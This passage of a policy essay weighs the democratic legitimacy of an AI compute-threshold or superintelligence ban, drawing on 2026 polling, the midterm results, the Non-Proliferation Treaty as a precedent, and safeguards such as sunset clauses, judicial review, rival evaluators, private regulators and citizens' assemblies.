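In the autumn of 2026, after AI had dominated the news for weeks, the Democratic pollster David Shor ranked it 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who quotes the ranking, also reports Shor's finding that AI's importance had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) ranked AI 11th of 16 issues, and 44% of registered voters called it very important to their vote. That share was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

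Voters can want a limit without caring enough to punish a politician who ignores it. They are even less likely to find out whether a bill sets its threshold at 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP. That leaves the details to people paid to follow them, including lobbyists for AI companies and staff at AI safety groups. The public may therefore approve of the aim and never notice who wrote the threshold, which is the best democratic argument for taking premise 5 seriously. But the same is true of most technical laws, and few people think drug safety rules are illegitimate because voters don't read them.

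Nearly three-quarters of voters also said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But candidates differ on dozens of issues, so this answer doesn't predict many votes. It wasn't even clear which party would benefit. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that Republicans had a small lead on handling AI in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena.

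Democrats then won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By the next day, they and allied independents had 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats, with two Senate races and 68 House races undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the result to frustration over prices, the war with Iran and government corruption.

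Rob Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He doesn't cite a survey for that ranking, and Pew's list suggests AI belongs lower. The new majority has a mandate to oppose President Trump, but it would be hard to argue that it has one to ban superintelligence.

Democrats would also lack the votes to act alone. With 54 to 56 senators, all voting together, they would need four to six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to 13 to reach the 67 that override a veto. An override also takes 290 votes in the House. Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. A limit passed over his veto would need support from both parties, which would give it an unusually strong claim to consent.

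Wiblin expects that support to come instead from a shocking AI accident, which he thinks could make Congress willing to act within days. He thinks the slogan would be "ban superintelligence" and that sympathisers should draft good legislation now. Careful drafting in advance is better than writing a law in a panic. But frightened legislators who had thought little about AI would be voting on a text that one side had prepared, and they might not have time to hear objections. Their consent would count for more if the law expired after a year or so and they had to vote again.

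### Who would an international threshold shut out?

Congress can give consent only for Americans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows what can happen when an international rule treats countries differently. Under the treaty, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, which limits the status to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. It has always refused to join, saying that the treaty discriminates.

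Most other countries accepted the inequality as part of a bargain. They gave up nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. All five still have nuclear weapons, so an inequality that was supposed to shrink has lasted more than half a century.

An AI treaty with a similar cut-off date would favour whichever countries had the most advanced models on that date. In 2026 that would certainly mean the United States and China. Countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria would probably be excluded, and so would any laboratory that started there later, however careful it was. A government that expected such a cut-off would also have a reason to rush to cross the threshold before the date.

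A ban that lets no country keep what it prohibits avoids this, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. MIRI's draft treaty also binds everyone, but the United States and China would control it, and they have only about 1.75 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. Nearly four-fifths of people would live under rules their governments could not amend or veto.

Miotti rejects a global regulator and wants a coalition of powerful countries to outlaw superintelligence on their own territory and prevent everyone else from developing it. The coalition would use its control over advanced chips, and "credible deterrence", against countries that had never agreed to the ban. Without their consent, its legitimacy would have to rest on a reason they could accept, which is that a superintelligence built in any country might kill people all over the world.

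That reason is good if the danger is real and the coalition obeys its own rule. An outside government would have to trust the coalition on both points unless it could examine the evidence and send inspectors to American data centres, just as the coalition would want to inspect that government's. Strong countries might dislike this, but if they refused, others could reasonably suspect that the ban protected their lead.

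### Safeguards and their costs

A legislature could write the threshold into the statute, as California's did. This weakens premise 2, because officials no longer choose the number. It would also suit the mood of American voters. Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) reports that about 7 in 10 said Congress wasn't doing enough to check the president. The drawback is that updates to the threshold would be slow. If algorithms get three times more efficient each year and legislators take five years to update the law, a model with the same abilities will by then need only 1/243 as much computing. Legislators could instead write a yearly reduction in the threshold into the law, though somebody would still have to advise them on the rate.

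A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, weakens premise 4. To repeal a permanent American ban over a president's veto, opponents need two-thirds of both chambers, so a friendly president and 34 senators can keep it in force for years after the movement has lost public support. If the ban expires by itself, 41 senators can normally end it by blocking a renewal. The clause makes it harder for a movement to keep a ban the public no longer supports, but it also lets a minority end a ban that most people still want. Congress let its ban on some semi-automatic weapons expire this way in 2004, after ten years. An AI developer could prepare its next model while waiting for the ban to expire.

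Judicial review lets a rejected laboratory challenge the decision, providing the appeal that fair procedure requires. It also weakens premise 2, since officials who have to defend their reasons in court have less freedom to reward allies. Anthropic's victory in California took six months. If the computing needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a laboratory that wins after six months faces rivals that need only about 59% as much computing as before. Faster hearings would help, but judges would then have less time to understand the evidence, some of which might be secret. Judges would also depend on expert witnesses from the same small field as the regulator's staff.

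Rules on conflicts of interest are relevant to premise 3, but they work better for financial interests than for beliefs. A government could extend them to cover research grants as well as company shares, and make officials declare who had paid for their previous work, but it would lose some of the few people who understand frontier models. Excluding effective altruists by name would be worse, because officials would have to question applicants about their beliefs. The government could then exclude people who doubted that AI was dangerous.

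Choosing evaluators with rival outlooks deals with beliefs more directly. Suppose a cautious evaluator wrongly fails 20% of safe models and misses 5% of dangerous ones, an optimistic evaluator wrongly fails 5% of safe models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can block a model, 24% of safe models fail and 1% of dangerous ones get through. If both must agree to block it, 1% of safe models fail and 24% of dangerous ones get through. Including both outlooks weakens premise 3, but the rule for settling disagreements then matters more than who is on the panel. A legislature should set that rule, because the right choice depends on which mistake the public would rather risk. This approach requires a second set of tests, and some evaluators may exaggerate their views to qualify as the opposition.

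Dean Ball's proposal for competing private regulators, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, addresses premise 1. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Joining would be voluntary, but a developer that chose a body and earned its certificate would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball compares the task to writing a constitution, which settles how people make decisions and leaves the goals to them.

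A laboratory that suspected one regulator of favouring effective altruists could go to another, perhaps one with a better way of judging open weights. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks shopped around for generous credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they return some of the judgement to the government that authorises the regulators. People harmed by a customer's misuse would also lose a chance to sue the developer. Because joining is voluntary, the system could not enforce a ban, though it could serve as an alternative to one or govern models below the banned level.

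Citizens' assemblies would bring in people with no stake in the AI industry or the safety community. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens, recruited by a polling company to reflect the population, spent five weekends on abortion. It recommended a much more liberal law, and in a 2018 referendum about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. A similar assembly could consider how much risk from AI is acceptable. If one adult in a thousand were an effective altruist, a random group of 99 would have about a 9% chance of including at least one.

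That weakens premises 3 and 5, but the members would learn about AI from speakers, and whoever invited the speakers could steer the members, so both sides should choose some of the speakers. The Irish process took about 18 months from the first of those weekends to the referendum, which may be too long if AI is advancing quickly. Will Fithian, a statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants companies to stop training frontier models immediately so that society can "deliberate broadly about how to proceed". That pause would give an assembly the time it needs, but somebody would have to impose it before the public had deliberated about it.

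Assemblies might be more useful at the end of a ban than at the beginning. After hearing from scientists who thought a superintelligence was safe to build and scientists who did not, an assembly could decide whether there was the "strong public buy-in" that the October 2025 statement requires. But its members would decide for one country, and people in every other country would have to live with the result.
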